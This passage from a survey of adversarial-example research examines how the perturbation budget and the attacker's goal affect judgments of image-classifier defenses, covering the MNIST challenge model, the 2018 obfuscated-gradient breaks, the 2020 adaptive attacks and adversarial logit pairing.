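| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |
| EAD, κ = 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.84 | 1.00 |

When the target was a randomly chosen wrong digit, EAD succeeded on 98.5% of images at κ = 50, while PGD succeeded on at most 68.5% at any budget.

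All the EAD images are far outside the L∞ limit, but their changes are smaller in L1 and L2 than some that the challenge allowed. An attacker who moves all 784 pixels by 0.3 makes a change of 235 in L1 and 8.4 in L2. At κ = 30, EAD's average change was about a seventh of that in L1 and about half in L2. Sharma and Chen also reported that PGD left visible noise on the digits even at 0.3, where it rarely fooled the model. They concluded that L∞ alone is a poor measure of visible change.

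Their evidence for "minimal" visual distortion is weaker than their evidence that the attack works. For the untargeted comparison, they printed EAD images made at κ = 10, where the attack succeeded on only 39.9% of digits. At κ = 50, the setting that produced the 99.6% success rate, the average L2 change was more than twice as large. They compared the κ = 10 images with PGD at 0.8, a budget large enough for an attacker to erase the digit. As with feature squeezing, they judged the distortion by eye and ran no test on people.

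### "Not a break", but a useful finding

Carlini and colleagues, including Mądry, later cited work by Sharma and Chen as an example of research that deliberately goes outside a defense's threat model. Under their rule, such work is "important and useful research" but "not a break of the defense".

Their other example was *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018). Song, Kushman and Shu used a generative network to produce new pictures of a chosen class and searched for ones that the classifier got wrong, then had people confirm that the pictures belonged to the class. These pictures fooled adversarially trained networks and networks with mathematical robustness guarantees. No perturbation budget applies to them, because there is no original image from which to measure a change.

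By this rule, the EAD results do not contradict the claim about the challenge model at 0.3. But Mądry and colleagues had also tested the model using PGD with L2 limits, and reported quite good accuracy even at 4.5, a size at which they thought people might also be confused. That report is hard to reconcile with the results of EAD at κ = 30, which fooled the model on 94.5% of digits with an average L2 change of 4.19.

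Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, showed that the L2 estimate was far off. They ran many attacks on each image and kept the smallest change that worked. The median L2 change needed to fool the challenge model was 1.4, barely more than the 1.1 for an undefended network. The most effective attack was the Boundary Attack, which needs only the network's final answer, not its gradients. At an L2 budget of 1.5, it left the model with 37% accuracy, while an iterative gradient attack much like PGD left it with 88%. In L0, the model was weaker than the undefended network, since fooling it took a median of four altered pixels, compared with nine.

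Schott and colleagues concluded that the model "overfits" to L∞. Their case is stronger than Sharma and Chen's because the changes were smaller and each attack minimized or limited the norm in question. It overturns the original paper's L2 estimate but doesn't break the L∞ claim.

### The drop between 0.3 and 0.4

The challenge model also fails in L∞ when the budget is only a little larger than 0.3. Mądry and colleagues reported this themselves, noting a "sharp drop shortly after" the training budget in the caption to their own plot of accuracy against ε. Later measurements show how steep it is, including those of Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*:

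| L∞ budget | Accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 88% | Schott and colleagues, best of many attacks |
| 0.3 | 92% | Tramèr and colleagues, PGD |
| 0.34 | 50% | Schott and colleagues, best of many attacks |
| 0.4 | 14.84% | Xu and colleagues, PGD |
| 0.4 | 7% | Tramèr and colleagues, PGD |

The network's first layer may explain why accuracy drops beyond 0.3. Mądry and colleagues found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of these had become a simple threshold. The filter outputs zero until a pixel's value passes a level β, so it ignores any change to a black pixel that is smaller than β. Training at 0.3 favors a β high enough to block changes of 0.3, but does not require one high enough to block changes of 0.4. Once the budget exceeds β, an attacker can push every black pixel past the threshold, and most of an MNIST image is black. The paper does not link the thresholds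 to the drop, but the explanation fits both findings.

Xu and colleagues used the drop to promote their own method. At 0.4, the challenge model scored 14.84%, while an otherwise undefended network scored 87.60% when a one-bit filter first turned every pixel black or white. Adding the same filter to the challenge model raised its score to 94.21%. At 0.2 and 0.3, adversarial training did better than the filter alone.

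The comparison at 0.4 is unfair to the challenge model, because the attacker in that experiment did not know about the filter. PGD looked for images that fooled the network without the filter, and the filter then erased most of the changes. Xu and colleagues said that an informed attacker could get around a filter used on its own. Schott and colleagues later tested a similar defense, an ordinary network whose input images were first rounded to black and white, with attacks that took the rounding into account. It kept 64% accuracy at 0.3, and half of its answers were wrong by 0.34, so its accuracy at 0.4 cannot have been above 50%. The two networks are not identical, but the 87.60% is probably due more to the uninformed attack than to the filter.

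Schott and colleagues also argued that the challenge model is not much better than such simple rounding. The medians support this, since both are 0.34, but at 0.3 the challenge model's accuracy is 88% and the rounding network's is 64%. Mądry and colleagues had also tried hand-coding the thresholds and other tricks the network had learned, but a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

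### Does the drop count against a claim of 0.3?

An attack at 0.4 does not disprove the claim, even though accuracy drops, because the authors claimed robustness only up to 0.3. They trained the model for that limit, published its failure beyond it and gave outsiders years to find an error within it.

The choice of 0.3 matters when it is used to rank defenses. Schott and colleagues proposed Binary ABS, which rounds an image's pixels to black or white and then picks the digit that best explains the result, based on what it has learned about how each digit looks. At 0.3, the challenge model had the higher accuracy under attack, 88% to 77%. But the median change needed to fool Binary ABS was 0.44, compared with 0.34 for the challenge model, and their curves put Binary ABS well ahead at a budget of 0.35. They called the challenge model's lead an artifact of the threshold. A lead at 0.35 would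 depend on the threshold just as much, so it is fairer to report that the curves cross. Binary ABS also makes gradients hard to compute, and Schott and colleagues conceded that this might have given it an unfair advantage under attack.

The drop also matters for practical use, because a real attacker has no reason to stop at 0.3. Carlini and colleagues defend norm limits on the narrower ground that a network that fails against small, bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, though passing this test doesn't show that a network is safe. On this view, the challenge model passed a necessary test that most defenses of its time failed.

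The criticism also assumes that a good classifier would keep its accuracy at 0.4. For MNIST, that assumption is doubtful.

### When the change alters the digit

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of classifier error. A classifier is too sensitive if its prediction changes when the digit has not, as in the usual adversarial example, and too invariant if its prediction stays the same when the digit has become a different one. Robust accuracy measures only excessive sensitivity, because it always compares the prediction with the original label. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already argued that training against excessive sensitivity can make excessive invariance worse.

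To find changes that alter the digit, the 2020 study took training images of other digits, rotated, shifted and resized them to line up with the original, and then moved the original towards the best match as far as the budget allowed. This method used no classifier at all. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a label that differed from the original:

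| L∞ budget | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the unaltered digits changed label. The steep rise in the last column makes sense given the pixel values. At 0.3, a white stroke can fade only to 0.7 and a new stroke on black can reach only 0.3, so the old stroke usually still dominates. At 0.4 the two values are 0.6 and 0.4, and at 0.5 both are 0.5, which is the grey-image case. The early argument for large MNIST budgets, that people read the altered digits easily, holds for noise but not for changes designed to redraw the digit.

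These rates cap the robust accuracy of any classifier that agrees with people, because it would give each redrawn digit its new label, which would be counted as an error. If the hand-made rates are typical, such a classifier could score at most about 74% at 0.3 and 12% at 0.4, though both figures are rough because the samples were small. The challenge model's 88% at 0.3 is still higher than such a classifier could achieve, and its 7% to 15% at 0.4 is close to the maximum.

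Agreement with people does not explain the model's low score at 0.4, however. On the automatically generated images that people relabeled, the model matched the new label 0% of the time at 0.3 and 16% at 0.4, compared with 33% and 51% for an undefended network. At 0.4, the challenge model therefore switches from right answers to wrong ones under PGD and also often keeps the old answer after the digit has changed.

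### Training for 0.4

Sharma and Chen tried to extend the defense by retraining the network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. This worked up to 0.3. At 0.4, accuracy fell to 11.35% on both clean and attacked images, and they concluded that 0.3 was the largest budget at which training could succeed. The network had evidently learned to classify every image as a 1, since 1,135 of the 10,000 MNIST test images are ones. Mądry and colleagues had described the same failure in networks that were too small for the attack they were trained against.

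The collapse was a failure of that training run, not a limit of the method. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network of the same design at 0.4, using a third of that budget in the first pass through the data, and it kept 90% accuracy against PGD at 0.4. By this usual measure, the drop disappears. But networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often about redrawn digits. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse on those digits than an undefended one, so a small budget reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

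A mathematical guarantee does not ensure that a model agrees with people either. In 2019, Huan Zhang and others published a network with a proof that it keeps the original label on 87% of test digits under any change up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% of them. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-altered digits. The proof is correct, but in many of these cases it guarantees an answer that people would call wrong. Binary ABS, the model that a threshold of 0.35 would have favored, keeps 60% robust accuracy at 0.4, but it matched people on only 8% of the automated images that people had relabeled.

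Networks can learn this because MNIST digits are centered, upright and nearly black and white, so the test set contains nothing like the redrawn images. A crude feature can then be both accurate and very robust. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and changes of 0.4 do not affect it much, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training digits, the networks became harder to train for large budgets and agreed with people more often, though still less often than an undefended network did.

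No choice of ε avoids both faults, because a harmless change to an image can be larger than a change that alters its meaning. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance measure without this problem would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a measure, a classifier could label any image correctly by comparing it with one example of each digit and choosing the nearest.

The same difficulty affects photographs at much smaller budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite Co and others (2018), who made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class, with a change of 16/255. They also cite Sharif and others (2018), who found that changes of 25/255 could reliably fool people labeling CIFAR-10 images. Yet two defenses, by Panda and others (2019) and Shaeiri and others (2020), aimed to make CIFAR-10 networks robust at 32/255. A high score at that budget could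 mean that the network fails to respond to changes that would alter how people label the image.

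## The 2018 breaks that kept to each defense's own budget

The disputes over feature squeezing and the MNIST challenge model arose because the attackers either had no stated budget or chose to exceed the one stated. In 2018, three researchers avoided this problem by attacking nine new defenses within the limits stated in the defenders' papers. They cut the accuracy of six to below 10%. Later breaks also kept to the defenders' limits.

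### Nine defenses from one conference

For *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner chose from the defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They selected those that claimed to resist a white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights and how the defense works. They left out two defenses with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed to resist only attackers without this knowledge.

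They pointed out that an attacker who ignores a defense's threat model can often fool it easily with imperceptible changes. They argued that a successful attack within the threat model proves the security claim wrong and shows that "the original evaluations were inadequate".

| Defense | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy in the defenders' tests | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (recodes each pixel value as a row of bits) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
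| Local intrinsic dimensionality, LID (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | – | 5% |
| Input transformations (such as JPEG compression) | ImageNet | L2 0.005, normalized | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (switches off random neurons) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | L∞ 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the image with a generative model) | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
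| Defense-GAN (rebuilds the image with a generative model) | MNIST | L2 0.005, normalized | 70% to over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | – | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.015 | 16% | 15% |

A dash means that Athalye and colleagues quote no earlier figure. The L∞ budget of 0.031 is the usual 8/255. Four of the papers also proposed adding adversarial training, which the table leaves out. With adversarial training, thermometer encoding had scored 80%. The new attack reduced that to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone.

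### A better search within the same budget

Seven of the nine defenses had looked strong because they disrupted the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out which way to change each pixel. Some rounded the image, some added randomness, and some passed it through a very long chain of computations. To get a usable gradient through steps such as rounding, Athalye and colleagues ran the defense unchanged but used a smooth approximation of the step when computing the gradient, a method they called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For random defenses, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Both techniques improve an attacker's search within the budget without enlarging it.

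Some of the attacks would have worked even with a much smaller budget. At 0.015, about half the permitted 0.031, thermometer encoding without adversarial training kept 1% accuracy and stochastic activation pruning kept 9%.

LID's inventors told Athalye and colleagues that they had meant it only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also gives different figures for the attack on LID in its table and in an appendix. In the appendix, the attack reduces accuracy to 2% within a budget of 0.015, and the detector passes 97% of the altered images as harmless. The table lists 5% accuracy and a budget of 0.031. Adding the 3% that the detector caught would explain the 5%, but not the larger budget.

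### The two budgets in L2

The budgets for Defense-GAN and the input transformations are both 0.005 in "normalized" L2 distance, but they cannot be on the same scale. For MNIST, the appendix equates a normalized distance of 0.0019 with an ordinary L2 distance of 1.45, so the normalized distance is the ordinary one divided by the number of pixels, 784. The largest successful change to Defense-GAN's images, 0.0051, was therefore about 4.0 in ordinary L2. By the same formula, a change of 0.005 to a 299 × 299 ImageNet photograph would be almost as large as turning the whole picture from black to white.

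The ImageNet figure is probably a root-mean-square change per value, which would mean that a typical value moved by about 1/255. But in the text, Athalye and colleagues give the root-mean-square limit as 0.05, or about 13/255, and as 0.01 in the defenders' own measure. If the defenders measured the change relative to the size of the original image, their 0.01 fits the smaller change.

Defense-GAN is also the weakest example of keeping to a stated budget. Its inventors had tested it with an L2 attack that had no limit on distortion, yet the attack fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time, a sign that it was faulty. Because they had set no L2 limit, Athalye and colleagues reported success within what they considered reasonable bounds. An L2 length of 4.0 is well below the ceiling of about 9 for MNIST, but it is more than twice the budget of 1.5 that other researchers had used.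 The attack still left 55% accuracy, so Athalye and colleagues counted it as only a partial break.

### Two claims that survived

Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for either form of adversarial training. At a budget of 0.015, cascade adversarial training kept only about 16% accuracy, while the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues kept over 70%. The claim for the cascade method was modest but true, because its inventors had tested it with a strong attack and reported the poor result.

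### Two defenses at CVPR 2018

The same year, Athalye and Carlini, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked two defenses accepted at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. With L∞ changes of up to 4/255 on ImageNet, they reduced both defenses to 0% accuracy. They also made the classifier give a chosen wrong label in 97% of attempts against one defense and 100% against the other.

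They described 4/255 as stricter than the limits in the original papers, which is not quite right for the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), a network that removes adversarial noise before classification. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) measured changes in L∞ and tested HGD at 4/255 and 16/255. The attack therefore matched the smaller test budget, and 0% accuracy at 4/255 also means 0% at 16/255.

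The other defense, Pixel Deflection, replaces some pixels with randomly chosen neighbors and then smooths the image. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) defined an adversarial example as an image close to the original, "where the norm used differs between attacks". It described the threat through six existing attacks. Some keep the L∞ or L2 change small, and another changes only selected pixels. Athalye and Carlini therefore had to choose a norm and a size themselves. They broke the defense with BPDA and PGD, which Prakash, Moran and colleagues had left out because they thought PGD did not scale well to large images.

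Athalye and Carlini kept to a budget Liao and colleagues had tested, but they let the attacker see the denoiser, so a defender could still object that the attacker knew too much. Liao and colleagues conceded in a footnote that their own white-box attacks "should be called oblivious attacks", meaning that the attacker does not know the defense is there. Athalye and Carlini argued that security against such an attacker is of no practical use, since any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place.

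### The rule of 2019

Carlini and colleagues made this practice a rule in 2019: "Attack work should always evaluate defenses under the threat model the defense states." The rule covers the norm as well as the size of the change. They give the example of a defense that claims robustness only to L2 changes of up to 1.5. Adversarial examples with an L∞ change below 0.1 would not count as a break of that defense.

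An attacker can search with any norm, provided that the final images meet the defense's limit. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 0.1 gives an L2 change of 5.5, far over an L2 budget of 1.5. But if no value changes by more than 0.027, the L2 change cannot exceed 1.5, so a successful L∞ attack within that limit would count against the defense's claim.

The rule lets defenders choose the norm and ε, though Carlini and colleagues ask them to justify the limit they place on the size of the change. They do not give defenders the same freedom to limit what the attacker knows or how long the attack runs. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense, and they doubt that any reasonable threat model would allow 100 steps of an attack but forbid 1,000. By those standards, the attack on HGD was fair, even though it went beyond the kind of attacker that Liao and colleagues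 had tested.

### Claims without a single budget

Carlini and colleagues write that without a threat model, proposed defenses are "often either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". A missing budget can cause either problem. If a defense is called "robust to small changes" with no size given, its inventors can dismiss every successful attack as too large. Anyone can refute a claim of robustness to changes of any size by replacing the image with a flat grey one.

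Feature squeezing came close to having no budget, because its inventors proposed the cap of 0.3 only after the attack. When a defense has no budget, an attacker can at least compare the changes needed to fool it with those needed to fool an undefended network. Athalye and colleagues did this for an idealized version of Defense-GAN that always rebuilt the image as well as its generator could. The average L2 change rose from 1.45 without the defense to about 2.1 with it, so the defense helped only a little.

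If a paper names several budgets, the smallest is the best one to attack. A classifier with 0% accuracy at that budget also has 0% at every larger one, but a break at the largest budget doesn't disprove the claims about smaller ones. Athalye and colleagues attacked the input transformations at the smallest budget their inventors had considered.

Results against specific attacks are harder to refute. Prakash and colleagues may have reported correct results for their six attacks, and a seventh attack would not change them. But they also presented Pixel Deflection as a defense against white-box attackers, who can choose any method. The result at 4/255 shows that the classifier was not robust even though it withstood the six attacks. Athalye and colleagues suggest more precise claims, such as 90% accuracy against an attacker with full white-box access who can make L∞ changes of up to 0.031.

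Some defenses are meant to improve robustness in general, not just under a particular norm. For these, Carlini and colleagues recommend simple additional tests, including random rotations and shifts, common kinds of image damage, and increasing amounts of random noise. Defenders should not train on these tests, because good scores would then be weak evidence of general robustness.

### Thirteen more defenses in 2020

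Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, applied the rule to thirteen defenses from three leading conferences. By then, most defenders were testing adaptive attacks themselves, but stronger ones still lowered the robustness of all thirteen. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, where the budget was 8/255:

| Defense | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
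|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training (keeps only the strongest signals in each layer) | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes (combines many two-way classifiers) | 57% | under 5% |
| ME-Net (deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image) | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup inference (blends the input with other images) | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (uses one detector per class) | 55% | 37% |

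The attackers kept to the defenders' budgets even when these were unusually small. They tested ensemble diversity training at only 0.01, where its accuracy fell from 48.4% to 0%. For EMPIR, which combines networks of different numerical precision, the defenders had reported 13.5% accuracy at 0.1. The new attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% with a smaller budget of 0.031.

The paper introducing one generative classifier reported results for several L∞ budgets and for L2 attacks. For simplicity, Tramèr and colleagues tested the classifier only at L∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their attack on the CIFAR-10 version always succeeded, so it would also succeed at any larger L∞ budget, but this doesn't prove that it would succeed at smaller ones.

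The budget for a defense based on a compressed form of the image was a number of pixels. Its inventors claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels. The new attack needed to change a median of only 14.8 pixels, about as many as for an undefended network. The defended network therefore misclassified at least half of the digits well within the budget, which contradicts the claim. Tramèr and colleagues had doubted the claim from the start because earlier work had found that changing 25 pixels could make people read a different digit.

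One of the thirteen defenses was a detector for altered speech recordings. The attack on it had no distortion limit, so Tramèr and colleagues reported the median distortion instead of the success rate. The median rose from 41 without the detector to 46 with it, on a scale of 65,536 possible values.

The inventors of all thirteen defenses were sent the findings before publication. Twelve groups replied, and all confirmed that the evaluations were accurate.

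### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Carlini and Tramèr later exceeded a defense's budget by accident. They and two other people wrote the first attack on "ensemble everything everywhere", a defense that uses several image resolutions. An error in their code let the attack change images by more than the budget allowed. When Fort reran the code, the change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds of the attack and about 30.5/255 after four. Fort reported the error in December 2024, and two of the four attackers acknowledged it within days.

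In the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues tested the defense at 8/255, the budget its inventors had used. They trained it with the inventors' published code and attacked 100 images from each dataset:

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a simplified version of the defense | 32.6% | 22.2% |
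| Averaging over the defense's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

From the fourth row on, each attack builds on the one above it. The defense combines its layers' predictions through a rule called CrossMax, which hides useful gradients. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average while searching for adversarial images, then tested those images on the full defense.

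Their second attack exceeded the perturbation budget during its search. It allowed changes of three times the limit for the first 30% of its steps and twice the limit for the next 30%, then returned to 8/255 for the rest. This is legitimate because only the final image has to meet the limit. To avoid repeating the earlier mistake, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images from their PGD attack and used a separate program to evaluate them on the original defense.

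Fort's own figure of over 20% on CIFAR-100 does not conflict with these results, because Fort had tested a stronger model that used all 54 layers of its network.

Fort also questioned whether 8/255 was a suitable budget. He argued that some successful attacks had changed what the picture showed, so the classifier's new answer was reasonable. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of possible labels. Most people saw the altered house as a road and the altered sea as a mountain, as the model had.

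Two images and a restricted choice of answers are weak evidence about the whole test set. Zhang and colleagues found some of their own perturbations recognizable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but not others. In the small human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people still gave the original label to about 90% of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255. Those images came from an attack on a different classifier, but changes in what people see are unlikely to explain a fall from 62% to 11%.

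## Adversarial logit pairing: a claim at a large budget, tested across budgets

Most of the 2018 attack papers reported a defense's accuracy at a single budget. In July of that year, three MIT researchers attacked adversarial logit pairing (ALP), the defense with the best published results on ImageNet, and also plotted their results at budgets from zero up to the defenders' limit. Within the claimed budget, they reduced the accuracy of a public ALP network to 0.6%, compared with the claimed 27.9%. ALP's inventors accepted the result but said the 27.9% came from other networks.

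### Training on pairs of scores

Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar logits to an image and to its attacked copy. In its simplest form, the training minimizes this sum:

$$L(x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta^*)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image x with label y. In the second term, f gives the logits, δ* is the perturbation an attack such as PGD finds, D measures the distance between the logits for the clean and perturbed images, and λ sets the weight of that distance.

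Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 9 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", and its attacked copy scores 7 and 6. The network classifies both as "cat". But if D adds up the squared differences, the penalty is 2² + 2² = 8, so training makes the two sets of scores more similar. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that ordinary adversarial training teaches a network that the altered picture shows a cat, but not that it resembles the original photograph. They hoped that pairing would make the network rely on meaningful features, such as the position of the ears.

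### The claim at 16/255

Kannan and colleagues reported that an Inception-v3 network reached 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD attacks, up from 1.5% for the best earlier defense. A larger ResNet-101 reached 30.2%. Accuracy on clean images was 72%. The L∞ budget was 16/255, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

The attacks were targeted and ran for only 10 steps. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that later attacks might succeed and that they had no proof the true robustness was close to the measured figure.

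### More steps within the same budget

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) first tested a network released by the method's inventors, using the inventors' evaluation code. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered the network's accuracy significantly. Engstrom et al. then wrote their own version of PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps.

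At a budget of 16/255, with randomly chosen target labels, the network classified 0.6% of the attacked images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.6%. When the attacker needed only to cause some wrong label, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

The attack needed more steps because ALP had made the loss harder to climb. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual test images and found that the loss close to the image was sometimes lower and bumpier than in an undefended network. A short attack could stall on the bumps, while a longer one usually got past them. This is a plausible side effect of the training, because the pairing penalty covers only the changes that the training attack finds, so a network can reduce the penalty by making harmful changes harder to find without removing them.

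### A different network

Engstrom and colleagues reported that the inventors acknowledged the result in private correspondence but said they had used different, unreleased networks for the paper. They added that the inventors were investigating those networks.

According to the notes accompanying the attack code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the attacked network was a ResNet-v2-50 that took 64 × 64 pixel images. The original paper's main results came from a different network, an Inception-v3. A later benchmark, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), included an ALP network that scored 49.0% on clean ImageNet images, far below the 72% in the original paper.

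The attack therefore refutes the claim for the released network, under the budget and goal that the inventors chose. It does not directly test the 27.9%, which only someone with the unreleased networks could check. But that figure is doubtful because it rests on 10-step attacks, and outsiders who ran longer attacks on ALP networks for ImageNet-type images found far less robustness in every network they tested.

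Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, raised another objection to the attack. Engstrom and colleagues had tested a network whose ordinary loss used only clean images. Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training on batches that were half clean and half attacked. Mosbach and colleagues tested both versions on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, using targeted attacks at 16/255:

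| Training | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images with ALP (the inventors' released network) | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half attacked images | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Half attacked images with ALP | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Only attacked images | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| Only attacked images with ALP | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released network looks the best of the five under the short attack but is the worst under the longest. Adding ALP to the recommended half-and-half training raised accuracy under attack by about four points. Training only on attacked images worked better still, and adding ALP to that raised accuracy under attack by just 0.2 points, or two of the 1,000 test images, while lowering clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%.

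Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two methods that take less computation because they need no attacks during training. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of different clean images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. Both fared worse than adversarial logit pairing. Mosbach and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with logit squeezing. At the usual budget of 0.3, it kept 70.6% accuracy under a standard PGD attack but only 5.0% after they tuned the attack and restarted it 10,000 times.

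### What the curves add

Engstrom and colleagues compared the ALP network with an undefended one at budgets from 0 to 16/255, plotting targeted and untargeted attacks separately. An accuracy of 0.6% at 16/255 refutes the claim, but it does not show whether the defense has no effect at any budget or works only at smaller ones.

Comparing the two networks only at 16/255 would not settle this either, because the undefended network also scores about 0% there. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that ALP had not increased robustness, but their example in the text was this comparison.

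Measurements at smaller budgets suggest a little robustness may have remained, though far too little to matter in practice. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, tested an ALP network for 64 × 64 images with a new attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves toward the original. With any wrong label counted as a successful attack, the network kept 42.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.0015, or about 0.4/255. An undefended ResNet-50 kept 37.0% at 0.0006, or about 0.15/255. The ALP network withstood changes about two and a half times as large. Its smaller images could explain some or all of that advantage, because they give an attacker fewer pixels to change.

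Both budgets are smaller than 1/255, one step of pixel value in an 8-bit image. ALP's inventors had claimed robustness at 16/255, but the ALP network's accuracy at 1/255 was at most 42.5%, because accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows.

Targeted attacks needed larger changes, but they also succeeded well below the claimed limit. At a budget of 0.04 (about 10/255), three targeted attacks each failed on only 0.6% to 1.5% of images. Brendel and colleagues had meant to choose budgets at which attacks would fail on about half the images, so they had greatly overestimated this network's robustness.

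### Any wrong label or a chosen one

Either the budget or the attacker's goal can alter the verdict on a defense when the other stays fixed.

Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks, citing Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who had recommended them for ImageNet. The dataset has 1,000 classes, some of them very similar, so an untargeted attack may only change the label from one dog breed to another. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this advice was meant for attackers. Producing a chosen label is harder than producing any wrong label, so a successful targeted attack is stronger evidence against a defense, but resisting targeted attacks alone is weaker evidence that a defense works.

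The tests by Brendel and colleagues show how much the goal can matter. These are the median L2 changes their attack needed:

| Network | Any wrong label | A chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| ALP, 64 × 64 images | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Undefended ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Adversarially trained network, CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 1.16 |

The ALP network was easier to fool than the undefended one when any wrong label counted, but harder to fool when the attacker needed a particular label. The networks are hard to compare because their image sizes differ, but that difference is the same in both columns, so it cannot by itself explain the reversal. A likelier cause is that Kannan and colleagues trained the ALP network on targeted attacks. Engstrom and colleagues had criticized that choice, and further tests by Mosbach and colleagues confirmed that training on untargeted attacks gave better robustness.

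Stronger ImageNet networks show the same gap. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, kept the ALP paper's budget and its targeted attacks but ran them for up to 2,000 steps. Their best network, which filters noise from its internal signals, kept 55.7% accuracy after 10 steps and 42.6% after 2,000. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, later attacked the published networks with both goals. They also tested networks trained for 4/255, and included their own method, which keeps the loss close to a straight line around each image:

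| Training method | Budget | Accuracy, any wrong label | Attacks that produced the chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| Feature denoising | 4/255 | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| Local linearization | 4/255 | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| Feature denoising | 16/255 | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| Local linearization | 16/255 | 6.1% | 43.8% |

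At 16/255, the denoising network kept 42.6% accuracy under the long targeted attack but only 7.5% when any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, so it could be called either fairly robust or nearly useless. At 4/255, targeted attacks almost never succeeded, but untargeted attacks still reduced accuracy to between 39% and 47%. A defender who reported only the targeted results at 4/255 could claim near-perfect resistance for networks that an attacker could fool on more than half of all images.

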